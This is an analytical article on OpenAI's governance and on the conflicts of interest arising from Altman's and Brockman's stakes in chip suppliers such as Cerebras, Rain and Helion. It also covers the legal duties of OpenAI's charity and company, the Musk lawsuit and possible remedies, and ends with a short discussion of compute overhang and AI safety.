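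The talks collapsed in September because the founders could not agree on who would control the new company. Musk wanted to be chief executive and hold a majority of the shares. He later testified that he had expected his majority to shrink quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. The Cerebras merger apparently never happened, as Data Center Dynamics reports, and OpenAI later turned to Microsoft for computing. Brockman still listed custom AI hardware among OpenAI's goals in January 2018, but OpenAI's first chip did not tape out until November 2025.

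### Sutskever's objection to Tesla

On 20 September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Sam Altman a list of concerns. One was that if they decided to buy Cerebras, Musk would probably do it through Tesla. Tesla's duty to maximise shareholder returns did not match OpenAI's mission, so the result might not be best for OpenAI. They asked why OpenAI could not buy Cerebras itself.

This was a reasonable worry. If Cerebras's chips had worked well and been scarce, Tesla's directors could have kept them for Tesla's own computers or sold them to Google. Tesla's shareholders could have objected if OpenAI got them cheaply. A contract might have reserved some chips for OpenAI, but Tesla would have decided anything the contract didn't cover, including what later chips were for. Musk led Tesla and co-chaired OpenAI, so he would have been on both sides of any negotiation between them.

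Buying Cerebras through OpenAI would have protected the charity's purpose only if OpenAI could have paid for it with donations. In September 2017, according to Zilis, Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions of dollars in donations but was unsure about more. Brockman and Sutskever thought hundreds of millions were possible. Cerebras had accumulated losses of $905 million by the end of 2025, so even hundreds of millions might not have been enough.

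OpenAI would therefore have needed investors, who, like Tesla's shareholders, would have expected a return. Five days before the email, Musk had registered a company for OpenAI as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. This structure would have weakened the investors' claims but not removed them, so Sutskever's objection to Tesla also applied, to a lesser degree, to the for-profit he was helping to plan.

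Tesla had the money to fund OpenAI, but its purpose did not fit OpenAI's. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, argued in January 2018 that OpenAI should attach itself to Tesla and use it as a "cash cow", because he saw no other way to raise money on Google's scale within a decade. OpenAI says joining Tesla would have immediately given it a billion-dollar budget, but its team did not want to work there.

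Exclusive access to Cerebras was probably worth less than the founders thought. Cerebras did not unveil its first whole-wafer chip until 2019, and the leading labs trained their models mainly on Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A charity that had spent most of its money on Cerebras would have had little left for the GPUs it needed in the meantime.

### Which rules bind the charity and which bind the company

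OpenAI now consists of two Delaware corporations: the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, and OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation that develops the models and buys the chips. The charity's founding document commits it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and not to "the private gain of any person". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, by a group of OpenAI's critics, quotes this commitment.

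Directors and officers of both organisations have a duty of loyalty, so they must put their organisation's interests ahead of their own. They can still approve a deal in which one of them has an interest. Section 144 of Delaware's corporation law generally protects such a deal if well-informed directors with no interest in it approve it in good faith, or if it is fair to the corporation. The person with the interest usually stays out of the decision.

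The same duty includes the corporate opportunity rule, which bars directors and officers from taking for themselves a business opportunity that belongs to their organisation. The leading Delaware case, *Guth v. Loft* (1939), concerned an executive who owned a supplier. Charles Guth was president of Loft, which ran sweet shops with soda fountains. He acquired most of the Pepsi-Cola company for himself, used Loft's money and staff to build it up, and sold its syrup to Loft. The Delaware Supreme Court made him give his Pepsi shares to Loft.

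Under *Guth*, an opportunity belongs to a corporation if it is in the corporation's line of business, the corporation can afford it, and taking it would put an executive in conflict with the corporation. If Musk had bought Cerebras for Tesla in 2017, he could have argued that OpenAI could not afford it. An executive can avoid most of the uncertainty about whether an opportunity belongs to the corporation by offering it to the board first. A corporation can also give up certain kinds of opportunity in advance.

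US tax law adds stricter rules for charities. Under section 501(c)(3), a charity loses its tax exemption if its earnings go to insiders or if it serves private interests more than incidentally. Section 4958 provides a more practical penalty for smaller abuses. If a charity pays one of its directors $12 million for equipment worth $10 million, the director must return the extra $2 million with interest and pay a $500,000 tax, which is 25% of the excess. If the director does not return the money, the director owes a further tax of 200% of the excess.

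Those tax rules apply to the charity, but OpenAI signs its chip contracts through the company, OpenAI Group. Section 4958 also covers benefits that pass through a company the charity controls, and the Treasury defines control as owning more than 50% of the stock by votes or by value. The Foundation owns much less than half of OpenAI Group by value, but it alone appoints the directors. It is unclear whether that counts as more than half of the votes, because the other shareholders can remove some directors. So the tax might not apply to a deal between OpenAI Group and one of its executives.

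Unlike the charity's directors, directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated public benefit. Courts rarely overturn their decisions on that balance if the directors are informed and have no personal interest. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue over it. At the $852 billion valuation that OpenAI (2026) announced in March, 2% is worth about $17 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering in June. If OpenAI completed the offering, the threshold would fall to $2 million in shares, which is enough at a listed company.

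| Rule | Applies to the charity | Applies to the company | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of loyalty | Yes, in service of the charitable purpose | Yes, towards the company and its shareholders | Attorneys general for the charity; shareholders for the company |
| Corporate opportunity rule | Yes | Yes, unless the company has given up the opportunity | The same |
| Ban on private benefit | Yes | No | The US tax authority |
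| Tax on excess benefits | Yes | Only if the charity controls it | The US tax authority |
| Duty to balance profit and public benefit | No, because its purpose comes first | Yes | Shareholders with enough shares |

Any shareholder, including the Foundation, can accuse an executive of self-dealing by bringing an ordinary loyalty claim on the company's behalf, and does not need a 2% stake to do so. Loyalty claims are therefore more useful against a bad chip deal than claims about the company's public purpose.

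### OpenAI's controls before and after October 2025

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, it announced that only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in it. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. These rules covered only stakes in OpenAI's own for-profit, so a director who owned shares in a chip supplier and none in OpenAI counted as having no stake.

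Investors' profits were capped at that time, and the nonprofit received anything above the caps. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) puts the nonprofit's ordinary stake at about 2%, based on reports from 2023. If a chip had added $10 billion to OpenAI's profits, the nonprofit would have received about $200 million while investors were below their caps, and possibly the full $10 billion once they had reached them.

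OpenAI replaced this system on 28 October 2025. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the Foundation's stake at that time as 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant for more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. New investors have since diluted the Foundation's stake. If the Foundation bought no shares in the March 2026 funding round, its stake probably fell to about 22%, worth around $190 billion.

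Some observers think the Foundation should have received a larger stake. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, argued that a fair price would have left the Foundation with over half of the company.

Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, instead emphasises the value of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI. He argues in *Built to benefit everyone* that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more the Foundation will have for its charitable work.

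The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the restructuring after OpenAI accepted their conditions. Delaware's attorney general legally represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The Foundation keeps the sole right to appoint the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security questions, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

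A chip purchase is normally a business decision, so OpenAI's directors can weigh the mission against profit. Not For Private Gain points out that under the old structure, the mission came before profit in every decision. If a university asked to buy Jalapeño chips at cost, for example, the directors could now refuse because shareholders would lose money.

The California Attorney General's (2025) agreement with OpenAI lists the decisions that need the Foundation's written approval, including changing the company's mission, selling the company and selling its material assets. The attorney general gets 21 days' notice of a shorter list of decisions, including a change of control. Neither list mentions chip orders, investments in suppliers or deals with companies in which an executive owns shares. Selling OpenAI's chip unit might need the Foundation's approval, but OpenAI could argue that a $10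 billion unit is not material to a company worth $852 billion.

The California agreement covers conflicts of interest in more general terms. It requires OpenAI to have "robust" conflict of interest policies, a majority of independent directors, and an audit and risk committee of only independent directors. That committee would be a sensible place to review a chip deal involving an executive. But the company's board decides which of its directors count as independent, and the agreement does not specify what the policies must contain.

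The Foundation's strongest power is its right to replace the company's directors, but the two boards are nearly the same. When the restructuring closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee. OpenAI agreed that, within a year, a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. If the company's board approved a bad chip deal, most of the Foundation directors reviewing it would already have approved it as company directors.

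The nonprofit's power over the company seems real but very hard to use against a successful chief executive. Its board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days, after employees and investors objected, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025), which goes a little too far given the dismissal. A disputed chip contract would give the board a much weaker reason to use its power.

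### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity owns it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's directors, would receive nothing if Anthropic's planned chip added $10 billion to the company's value.

The trustees therefore have no financial reason to favour a profitable chip deal. OpenAI's Foundation does, and *Not For Private Gain* warns that the Foundation's warrant in particular could make it favour speed over caution. But nobody outside Anthropic has the role that the attorneys general have at OpenAI. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the company and large, long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust's terms. Anthropic also said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

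For a chip project, the main difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is who would bear the loss from a bad deal. If they overpaid a supplier, Anthropic's loss would fall on its shareholders, while part of OpenAI's would fall on money meant for charity.

### A $10 billion chip project under four owners

Suppose a chip project costs $2 billion and, if it succeeds, is worth $10 billion to its owners. The charity owns 26% of the lab, as the Foundation did in October 2025. Each owner pays in proportion to its stake in the project. The example ignores taxes and any savings on the lab's computing.

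| Owner of the project | What reaches the charity if it succeeds | What the charity loses if it fails | Who must approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charity | $10 billion | $2 billion | The charity's board, and the lab's board for any orders |
| The lab | $2.6 billion | $520 million | The lab's board |
| A separate firm, 10% owned by the lab | $260 million | $52 million | The lab's board for its investment and orders |
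| A separate firm, 10% owned by the lab's chief executive | Nothing | Nothing, unless the lab has lent it money or paid in advance | Directors of the lab with no interest in the firm, for any orders |

The Foundation would make the most money by owning the chip project itself, but it would also take the most risk. Unlike OpenAI in 2017, it could afford the $2 billion, which is only about 1% of what its shares are probably worth, though making the chips in large numbers would cost far more. Much of its wealth exists only on paper, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy notes, so it would have to sell shares or borrow. It would also be putting more money into AI when nearly all its wealth already depends on one AI company.

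If the lab owns the project, its other shareholders provide 74% of the money and receive 74% of the gain. OpenAI owns its Jalapeño design this way. The charity takes on much less risk and does not need to provide cash, but its directors have no separate vote on the project.

When the lab owns only 10% of a separate chip firm, the charity's share of the firm falls to 2.6%. The other investors put up $1.8 billion and bear most of the loss if the chip fails. The lab's orders can still expose the charity to a much larger loss than the lab's shares in the firm do. If the lab had promised to buy $5 billion of chips that proved useless, the charity would bear $1.3 billion of that loss through its stake in the lab.

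In the last case, the chief executive pays $200 million for shares that become worth $1 billion. The charity pays nothing and receives nothing. Whether this is fair depends partly on how the executive got the shares. If the lab could have bought them and the executive never offered them to its board, a court might apply *Guth v. Loft* and order the executive to give them to the lab. The lab would then own 10% of the firm, and the charity would be $260 million better off.

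The price of the chips can matter more to the charity than who owns the project, for example if the lab pays $1 billion more than the chips are worth.

| Owner of the project | Effect on the charity of a $1 billion overpayment by the lab | Who gains or loses the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The charity | Gains $740 million | The lab's other shareholders lose $740 million |
| The lab | None | Nobody, because the lab is paying itself |
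| A separate firm, 10% owned by the lab | Loses $234 million | The firm's other owners gain $900 million; the lab's other shareholders lose $666 million |
| A separate firm, 10% owned by the chief executive | Loses $260 million | The executive gains $100 million and the firm's other owners $900 million; the lab's other shareholders lose $740 million |

If the Foundation owned the chip project, Microsoft and OpenAI's other investors would be the ones with reason to complain, because the Foundation appoints the lab's directors and would gain 74 cents from every extra dollar the lab paid for chips. Directors who sat on both boards would owe loyalty to both sides. It would be safest for each side to negotiate through directors who serve only on its board, but the Foundation would have at most two such directors unless it appointed more.

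If an outside firm saved the lab $10 billion on computing, the charity would gain $2.6 billion through its shares in the lab, as much as it would from a successful project that the lab owned. A nonprofit parent therefore has a strong reason to make sure that its lab gets a good price on computing, but no general reason to insist that the lab own a chip company.

That is hardest to ensure when the chief executive owns part of the supplier. The example assumes that the executive owns no shares in the lab, and so gains $100 million from the overpayment and loses nothing. Altman has no disclosed equity in OpenAI, according to PitchBook (2026). Recusal from the contract helps, but the executive may still influence the subordinates who choose the chips.

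The tax on excess benefits might not help either. It treats a company as an insider only if insiders and their families hold more than 35% of its votes, so a firm in which the executive owns 10% would usually fall outside the rule. The tax authority would have to show first that the rule applies to the lab's contracts, and then that the executive benefited indirectly. The attorneys general supervise the charity, so they would have to argue that its directors failed in their duty by leaving the lab's board in place. In practice, the charity's best protection is a group of lab directors who have no interest in the supplier, know about the executive's shares before they approve the order, and can compare its price with other offers.

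## Lab leaders who own shares in chip suppliers

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman owned shares in Cerebras when OpenAI signed its contract with the company in December 2025. Altman had also invested in Rain AI, a chip startup that OpenAI once planned to buy from, and in 2023 he tried to raise money for a new chip company.

### How a stake can influence a chip decision

A personal stake can affect a decision well before price negotiations begin. A lab has time to test only a few chips properly, and an executive who has invested in a startup already knows its founders and believes in its design. Altman's dealings with Helion, a fusion power company in which he has a $1.7 billion stake, are an example from outside the chip industry. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reports his testimony that in late 2022 he asked OpenAI's board to explore working with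 Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. He said he was "recused from it on both sides" when the companies signed an agreement in 2024, but he had already recommended Helion by then.

Owning shares in a supplier can also make an executive less careful about the price the lab pays. Altman owned about 0.04% of Cerebras. If OpenAI overpaid by $1 billion and Cerebras became worth $1 billion more, he would gain roughly $370,000. He owns no OpenAI shares directly, so he would lose nothing. Brockman would gain about $330,000 on his Cerebras shares but lose around $35 million on his OpenAI stake, which is worth almost $30 billion, so he has a strong financial reason to want OpenAI to get a good price.

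An executive who owns shares in a supplier can gain much more from the announcement of an order than from the lab overpaying for it. Altman's Cerebras shares gained $4.7 million between September 2025 and January 2026, though probably not only because of the OpenAI contract. OpenAI would have had to overpay Cerebras by more than $12 billion for him to make as much from the overpayment. An executive can therefore profit from an order even if the lab pays a fair price, and can profit again by publicly praising the supplier at the right time.

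A lab leader who owns shares in a company that the lab might deal with has a possible conflict of interest. It becomes an actual conflict when the leader takes part in a decision that could change the value of those shares. Showing that this harmed the lab requires evidence that it paid too much, chose a worse chip or lost an opportunity because of the leader's shares.

### Altman's and Brockman's shares in Cerebras

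Altman and Brockman both first invested in Cerebras in 2017, the year OpenAI's founders considered merging with it. Fahrutdinov's *Sam Altman made tens of millions of dollars on OpenAI partner's IPO* reports that Altman had 89,373 shares at the end of 2025. Glitchwire puts Brockman's holding at about 78,000. The table shows what those shares were worth at different prices, assuming neither man sold any.

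| Share price | Altman's shares | Brockman's shares |
|---|---|---|
| $36.23 (private sale, September 2025) | $3.2 million | $2.8 million |
| $89.02 (private sale, January 2026) | $8.0 million | $6.9 million |
| $185 (public offering, May 2026) | $16.5 million | $14.4 million |
| $99.56 (close on 30 November 2026) | $8.9 million | $7.8 million |

On 4 May 2026, one of Elon Musk's lawyers questioned Brockman about these shares in court. *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Brockman said he had owned them at various times when OpenAI was discussing whether to buy Cerebras. Glitchwire reports that Brockman argued in a 2017 email that exclusive access to Cerebras's hardware would give OpenAI an overwhelming advantage over Google. Neither he nor Altman told Musk about their shares at the time. Brockman acknowledged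 the overlap but said it "wasn't something on my mind".

Brockman had an actual conflict of interest in 2017, because he was recommending a merger with Cerebras, a company he partly owned. He may well have been sincere. Ilya Sutskever was just as enthusiastic about the chips in his own emails, though Cerebras lists him as an investor too. The merger never happened, so OpenAI lost nothing from the conflict.

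It is harder to tell whether there was an actual conflict over the 2025 contract. Altman testified that he had recused himself from key discussions with companies he had invested in. The recusals Reuters describes concern Helion and Reddit. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also asked about the Cerebras deal, but Reuters does not report any answer about who negotiated or approved it for OpenAI.

Altman helped promote Cerebras. The Information reported that he appeared in a video for its share offering and called its chips "the best high-speed inference offering in the world right now". His October 2026 post calling Cerebras a "close partner" also helped him personally. International Business Times' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Called Cerebras a 'Close Partner.' Its Stock Surged* (2026) reports that the stock then rose by up to 9.5%, which would be worth about $850,000 to Altman at the late November price.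 OpenAI's own holding gained far more, so he would have had good reason to reassure investors even if he had owned no shares himself.

The holdings were not secret. According to Russell in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*, Cerebras's website names Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and OpenAI director Adam D'Angelo as investors. But the value of Altman's shares became widely known only when Molo showed the court a list of Altman's investments.

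There is no good evidence that the shares harmed OpenAI. The price it pays Cerebras seems fairly normal, and it chose Nvidia's chips for the Ultrafast service, which is some evidence that its leaders' shares do not determine which chips it uses. But OpenAI has not published the offers it compared before signing the Cerebras contract, so outsiders cannot rule out that it could have got a better deal.

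The Cerebras shares are also a tiny part of Altman's investments. The court exhibit listed his stakes in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The stakes came to more than $2 billion, of which Cerebras accounted for $3.2 million. His Helion stake presents a far larger conflict, because it equals almost a third of the company's reported $5.4 billion value. If OpenAI overpaid Helion by $1 billion, Altman could gain about $300 million.

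Brockman has conflicts with other suppliers too. WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reports that he testified to having invested in Helion and in CoreWeave, which rents Nvidia chips to OpenAI.

### Rain AI

Rain AI was founded in 2017 to make chips that do calculations close to where they store data, which can save time and power. Altman invested in 2018. WIRED reported in December 2023 that he had personally put in more than $1 million.

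In 2019, the year Altman became OpenAI's chief executive, OpenAI signed a non-binding letter of intent to spend $51 million on Rain's chips once they were available. The purchase depended on a successful trial. OpenAI never bought any of the chips, according to Palazzolo's *OpenAI Acquired Patents from Altman-Backed AI Chip Startup Following Failed Acquisition* (2026).

Even a letter like this can help a startup's existing investors, because the startup can show it to new investors as proof that a leading lab wants its product, and they may then pay more for its shares. Altman could have benefited without OpenAI spending anything. Whether he had an actual conflict depends on his part in the decision to sign the letter. There seems to be no public account of his part in it or of what he told the board about his shares.

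Rain had trouble raising money in early 2025 and looked for a buyer. Palazzolo reports that Rain's leaders talked to Richard Ho, then OpenAI's head of hardware, who said he was not interested in Rain's inventions but might want some of its staff. Rain then had to rank all its employees in a spreadsheet and list their strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI did not hire any of them as a group, and Rain laid off nearly everyone in June 2025.

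A few months later, OpenAI bought some of Rain's patents after all, for an undisclosed price. This purchase deserves more scrutiny than the letter of intent because OpenAI paid money to a failed company that its chief executive had invested in. OpenAI may have found the patents useful for its own chip. An independent valuation would help show whether it paid a normal price.

Rain's case is weak evidence that Altman's investments steer OpenAI's spending. If Altman had been determined to protect his investment, he could have pressed OpenAI to buy Rain while it still had employees. Palazzolo similarly concludes that Altman's backing doesn't guarantee a startup much help from OpenAI. The condition in the 2019 letter also worked as it should have, since OpenAI owed nothing unless the chips passed a trial.

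### Altman's chip venture

In the weeks before OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023, Altman was travelling in the Middle East to raise money for a new chip company, code-named Tigris. *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East* (2023), a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune, describes a plan to make chips similar to Google's TPUs. The new chips would compete with Nvidia's on price and lower OpenAI's cost of running ChatGPT. Altman was seeking tens of billions of dollars for this company and a separate device business, and had talked to SoftBank and to the Saudi and Abu Dhabi state funds.

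According to Fortune (2024), the plan had grown by January 2024 to include a worldwide network of chip factories, because Altman feared that the world would not have enough chips for AI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's Sam Altman in talks with Middle East backers over chip venture* (2024) reported that he had spoken to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees some of Abu Dhabi's largest state funds and chairs G42, a technology group that was a major customer of Cerebras.

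None of these reports says how much of the company Altman would have owned, or whether OpenAI would have owned any of it. In February 2024, The Wall Street Journal described a partnership in which OpenAI, chipmakers, power companies and other investors would pay for the factories. Existing chipmakers would run them, and OpenAI would promise to be a major customer.

The ownership matters because Altman would have been on both sides of that promise. If he had owned 10% of the chip company and it had sold $10 billion a year to OpenAI, a price 5% too high would have earned him $50 million a year, more than his Cerebras shares have ever been worth. Without shares, he would still have had to divide his time between two companies, but he would not have profited personally from a high price.

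Altman may also have used OpenAI's popularity to raise money for the venture. In late 2023 OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares, and SoftBank and other interested buyers had to join a waiting list. Bloomberg's sources said Altman urged investors to consider his new ventures in the meantime. Investors met him as the head of OpenAI, so the board had good reason to ask whether OpenAI should get something in return.

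At least some directors knew about the fundraising. Sutskever and his allies on the board reportedly objected to Altman using OpenAI's name to raise money and worried that the new companies might not follow the same governance rules. It is unclear how much Altman himself had told them.

Accounts also differ on how much Altman's outside interests contributed to his dismissal. In a memo to staff, Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, blamed a breakdown in communication and ruled out malfeasance and financial practices as causes. An April 2026 Wall Street Journal article, quoted in a letter by the House Oversight Committee (2026), reported that the directors were troubled by how "little they knew" about Altman's investments. Both accounts can be true, because not knowing what Altman owned would be a communication problem for the board even if he had done nothing wrong.

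The directors also had wider complaints. In *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report that Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, testified about a pattern of behaviour related to his honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman rejected that description in court.

The chip company, Tigris, apparently never got started. Reuters reported in October 2024 that OpenAI had dropped the factory plan for now because of the cost and time involved. By then OpenAI was designing its own chip with Broadcom. OpenAI's shareholders own that design, so the conflict Tigris might have caused never arose.

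### The verdict and later inquiries

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024. His claims included unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, which means misusing money given for a charitable purpose. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took about two hours to reject the claims because he had sued too late. It did not rule on their merits (Fortune, 2026).

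The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers made the decision. She accepted the jury's unanimous finding that Musk had missed the three-year time limit, saying that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported it, and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to DW.

The verdict therefore does not settle whether Altman and Brockman engaged in self-dealing. The Cerebras contract came after Musk's lawsuit, so his delay in suing does not mean that someone else would be too late to challenge the contract.

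After Altman's return in 2023, OpenAI's board had already set up an audit committee to review potential conflicts of interest involving directors and officers, according to the Journal article quoted by the House Oversight Committee. In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the law firm WilmerHale had finished reviewing Altman's dismissal and attributed it to a breakdown in trust. OpenAI promised a stronger conflict of interest policy but published no full report, so outsiders could not see whether the review had examined any of Altman's chip investments.

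The trial led to several new requests for scrutiny. On 8 May 2026 the House Oversight Committee asked OpenAI for a briefing on the audit committee and for all its conflict of interest policies since 2015. Four days later, ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to look closely at OpenAI's filings before it sells shares to the public. They accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing", according to *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*, published by the West Virginia Attorney General's Office.

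*State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that the attorneys general were worried about state pension funds, which they expect to become "forced buyers" of OpenAI shares through index funds. They also argued that Altman's finances have little connection to OpenAI's success because he has no direct stake in the company. That argument has some force, since Brockman, unlike Altman, has a huge OpenAI stake that gives him a reason to resist a bad chip deal.

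In late May, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of groups critical of OpenAI, asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate the Cerebras contract. The coalition cited section 5233 of the state's Corporations Code, which covers deals between a charity and its own directors. According to Hoodline (2026), such deals can be approved or challenged under that section, and the attorney general has a role in both. The coalition may have trouble applying it here, because the OpenAI Foundation is a Delaware charity and OpenAI's company, not the foundation, made the contract.

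OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, gave the board's main public reply when he testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his outside interests (Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin, 2026, *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO*). Taylor is in a better position than anyone outside the company to know what Altman told the current board. But he joined the board after Altman's dismissal, so he has no first-hand knowledge of what Altman told earlier directors.

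Politics may partly explain the scrutiny of Altman. All ten attorneys general are Republicans, and the House committee's chairman, James Comer, supported Musk's work for the government in 2025. Their questions about who approved OpenAI's deals are still reasonable, but they are not evidence that anyone broke the law.

### Reasons to allow such stakes

Investors in a chip startup can't know whether it will one day supply a frontier lab. Altman bought his first Cerebras shares eight years before OpenAI signed a contract with Cerebras, when few people had heard of either company. A rule against every investment that might later create a conflict of interest would exclude many people who understand the industry well enough to run a lab.

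Early investors may also bring useful knowledge. They follow a startup's progress for years, hear about problems it doesn't advertise, and can call its founders directly. OpenAI was running a coding model on Cerebras's chips within five months of signing the contract, and it may have helped that the two companies had known each other for a long time.

However, an executive keeps that knowledge after selling the shares, and a lab that places a $20 billion order will get the supplier's attention even if its executives own no shares. These benefits are therefore better reasons to let executives invest early than to let them keep their shares once the lab starts negotiating.

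The timing also weakens the defence of the Cerebras shares. Altman and Brockman bought them long before the 2025 contract, but in the same year that OpenAI considered a merger with Cerebras. They may have used what they learned at OpenAI, a charity, to make money for themselves if they invested after it became interested in Cerebras, but not if they invested before. The published accounts of the trial give the year but not the order of events.

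Altman's many investments also mean that if he properly stays out of every deal with the nine companies on the court's list, OpenAI has to make some of its largest decisions without its chief executive.

### What each remedy would have changed at Cerebras

Disclosure would have been the easiest remedy in 2017. If Brockman had told Musk about his shares, Musk could have asked someone who owned none to assess the chips. The founders might still have pursued the merger, since Musk was open to it, but they would have known how much weight to give Brockman's advice. By 2025 the board could have found the investors' names on Cerebras's website, so a statement from OpenAI about who negotiated and approved the contract would have been more useful than disclosure of the shares.

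OpenAI's future share offering may not force it to publish that information. SEC rules generally require a company to describe deals worth more than $120,000 in which an executive has a material interest, but they exempt an interest that comes only from owning less than 10% of the other company. Altman's Cerebras shares are far below that limit, even combined with those of OpenAI's other leaders. 杨 reports that OpenAI may start the offering process in 2027.

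Recusal was also practical for the 2025 contract, because at least five directors would have remained to approve it if Altman and D'Angelo had both stayed out. But recusal has to begin before the lab chooses a supplier, and the person with the conflict has to leave the room. When Molo asked about OpenAI's 2024 deal with Reddit, a company in which Altman was then a large shareholder, Altman said that the board would approve the final terms and that he "had other people in the room" with him. He called this a standard recusal, but he could still influence the terms that reached the board.

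The people who take over must also be independent of the executive. Brockman would have been a poor substitute for Altman on Cerebras because he owned shares in it and had financial ties to Altman. In 2017 Altman gave him a stake, then worth $10 million, in Altman's family office. The manager of Musk's family office warned at the time that this could give Brockman "a greater allegiance to Sam".

Employees may hesitate to criticise a chief executive's investment. When Altman proposed that OpenAI put about $500 million into Helion, some employees avoided an internal channel set up to discuss it because they feared their comments might end up in court, according to reporting quoted by the House Oversight Committee. OpenAI's engineers could have had similar worries about criticising Cerebras. Recusal would work better if engineers reported their test results directly to directors who owned no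 shares in the supplier.

A full recusal would also have covered public statements. Someone else from OpenAI could have appeared in Cerebras's video and answered investors' concerns in October. That might have made the endorsement less effective, but viewers would not have had to wonder whether the speaker had a personal reason to give it.

Independent pricing would have provided the evidence that is now missing. Cerebras's chips are unusual, so an adviser could not just look up the price of an equivalent. The adviser could compare the cost of a million tokens at the same speed on Cerebras and Nvidia systems, and ask what Cerebras charges other large customers. Section 5233 contains a helpful test, even if it does not apply to OpenAI. It requires a charity's directors to conclude, after a reasonable investigation, that the charity could not have got a better deal with reasonable effort. But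 a fair price would not have stopped Altman's shares from rising in value when the companies announced the contract.

Selling the shares before negotiations began would have removed that benefit too. At the September 2025 price, Altman would have received $3.2 million and missed about $5.7 million in gains through the end of November 2026, a small amount for someone whose fortune Forbes estimates at $4 billion. Brockman, who holds almost $30 billion in OpenAI shares, would have given up about $5 million.

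Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, but both men could have given theirs to a charity. A sale after the announcement would have been much less useful, because they would have kept the increase in value that OpenAI's order helped to create. For small holdings like these, an early sale is the best remedy, since it costs the executives little and the board no longer has to monitor what they say or whom they meet.

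Offering the Cerebras investment to OpenAI first would have made little financial difference. If OpenAI had bought Altman's and Brockman's shares in 2017, those shares would have been worth about $17 million in late November 2026, while the shares OpenAI received through its warrant were worth $1 billion. OpenAI also needed its money for GPUs in 2017, so it might sensibly have refused. A recorded refusal would have protected the two men from the later accusation that they had taken an opportunity belonging to the charity.

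The same rule would have mattered much more for Altman's chip venture. Before approaching investors, he would have had to explain to OpenAI's board the plan and how much of the company he expected to own. The board could then have chosen to make the chips within OpenAI, asked for a share of the new company, or let Altman go ahead on condition that he took no shares.

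## Effects on AI safety and outside oversight

Critics also objected to Altman's chip venture on safety grounds, because it seemed to contradict an argument he had made earlier in 2023. They worried that more chips could make AI dangerous sooner. A lab's own chip raises a milder version of that worry. It also affects what governments can learn about the lab, how well the lab can protect its models, and how many companies control advanced AI.

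### The computing surplus argument

In OpenAI's February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman argued for a gradual transition, which would give people time to adapt and researchers time to solve safety problems. He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought it would be safest for AGI to arrive early and then lead slowly to far more powerful systems (a slow takeoff), partly because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

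A compute overhang is a surplus of computing power that a new AI method could suddenly put to use. Suppose a lab discovers how to make a model that can do most of an AI researcher's work. Enough chips to run 1,000 copies would give the lab a useful extra workforce, but with enough for a million, its models might improve their successors faster than anyone could check the results. The discovery would be safer if made while chips are scarce, because the lab would have to wait for factories to make more.

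Altman's plan for a worldwide network of chip factories emerged less than a year later. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* pointed out that hurrying towards AGI to avoid a surplus makes little sense for someone who is also trying to create one. The article also doubted the essay's other reason for hurrying, that short timelines make it easier for labs to coordinate.

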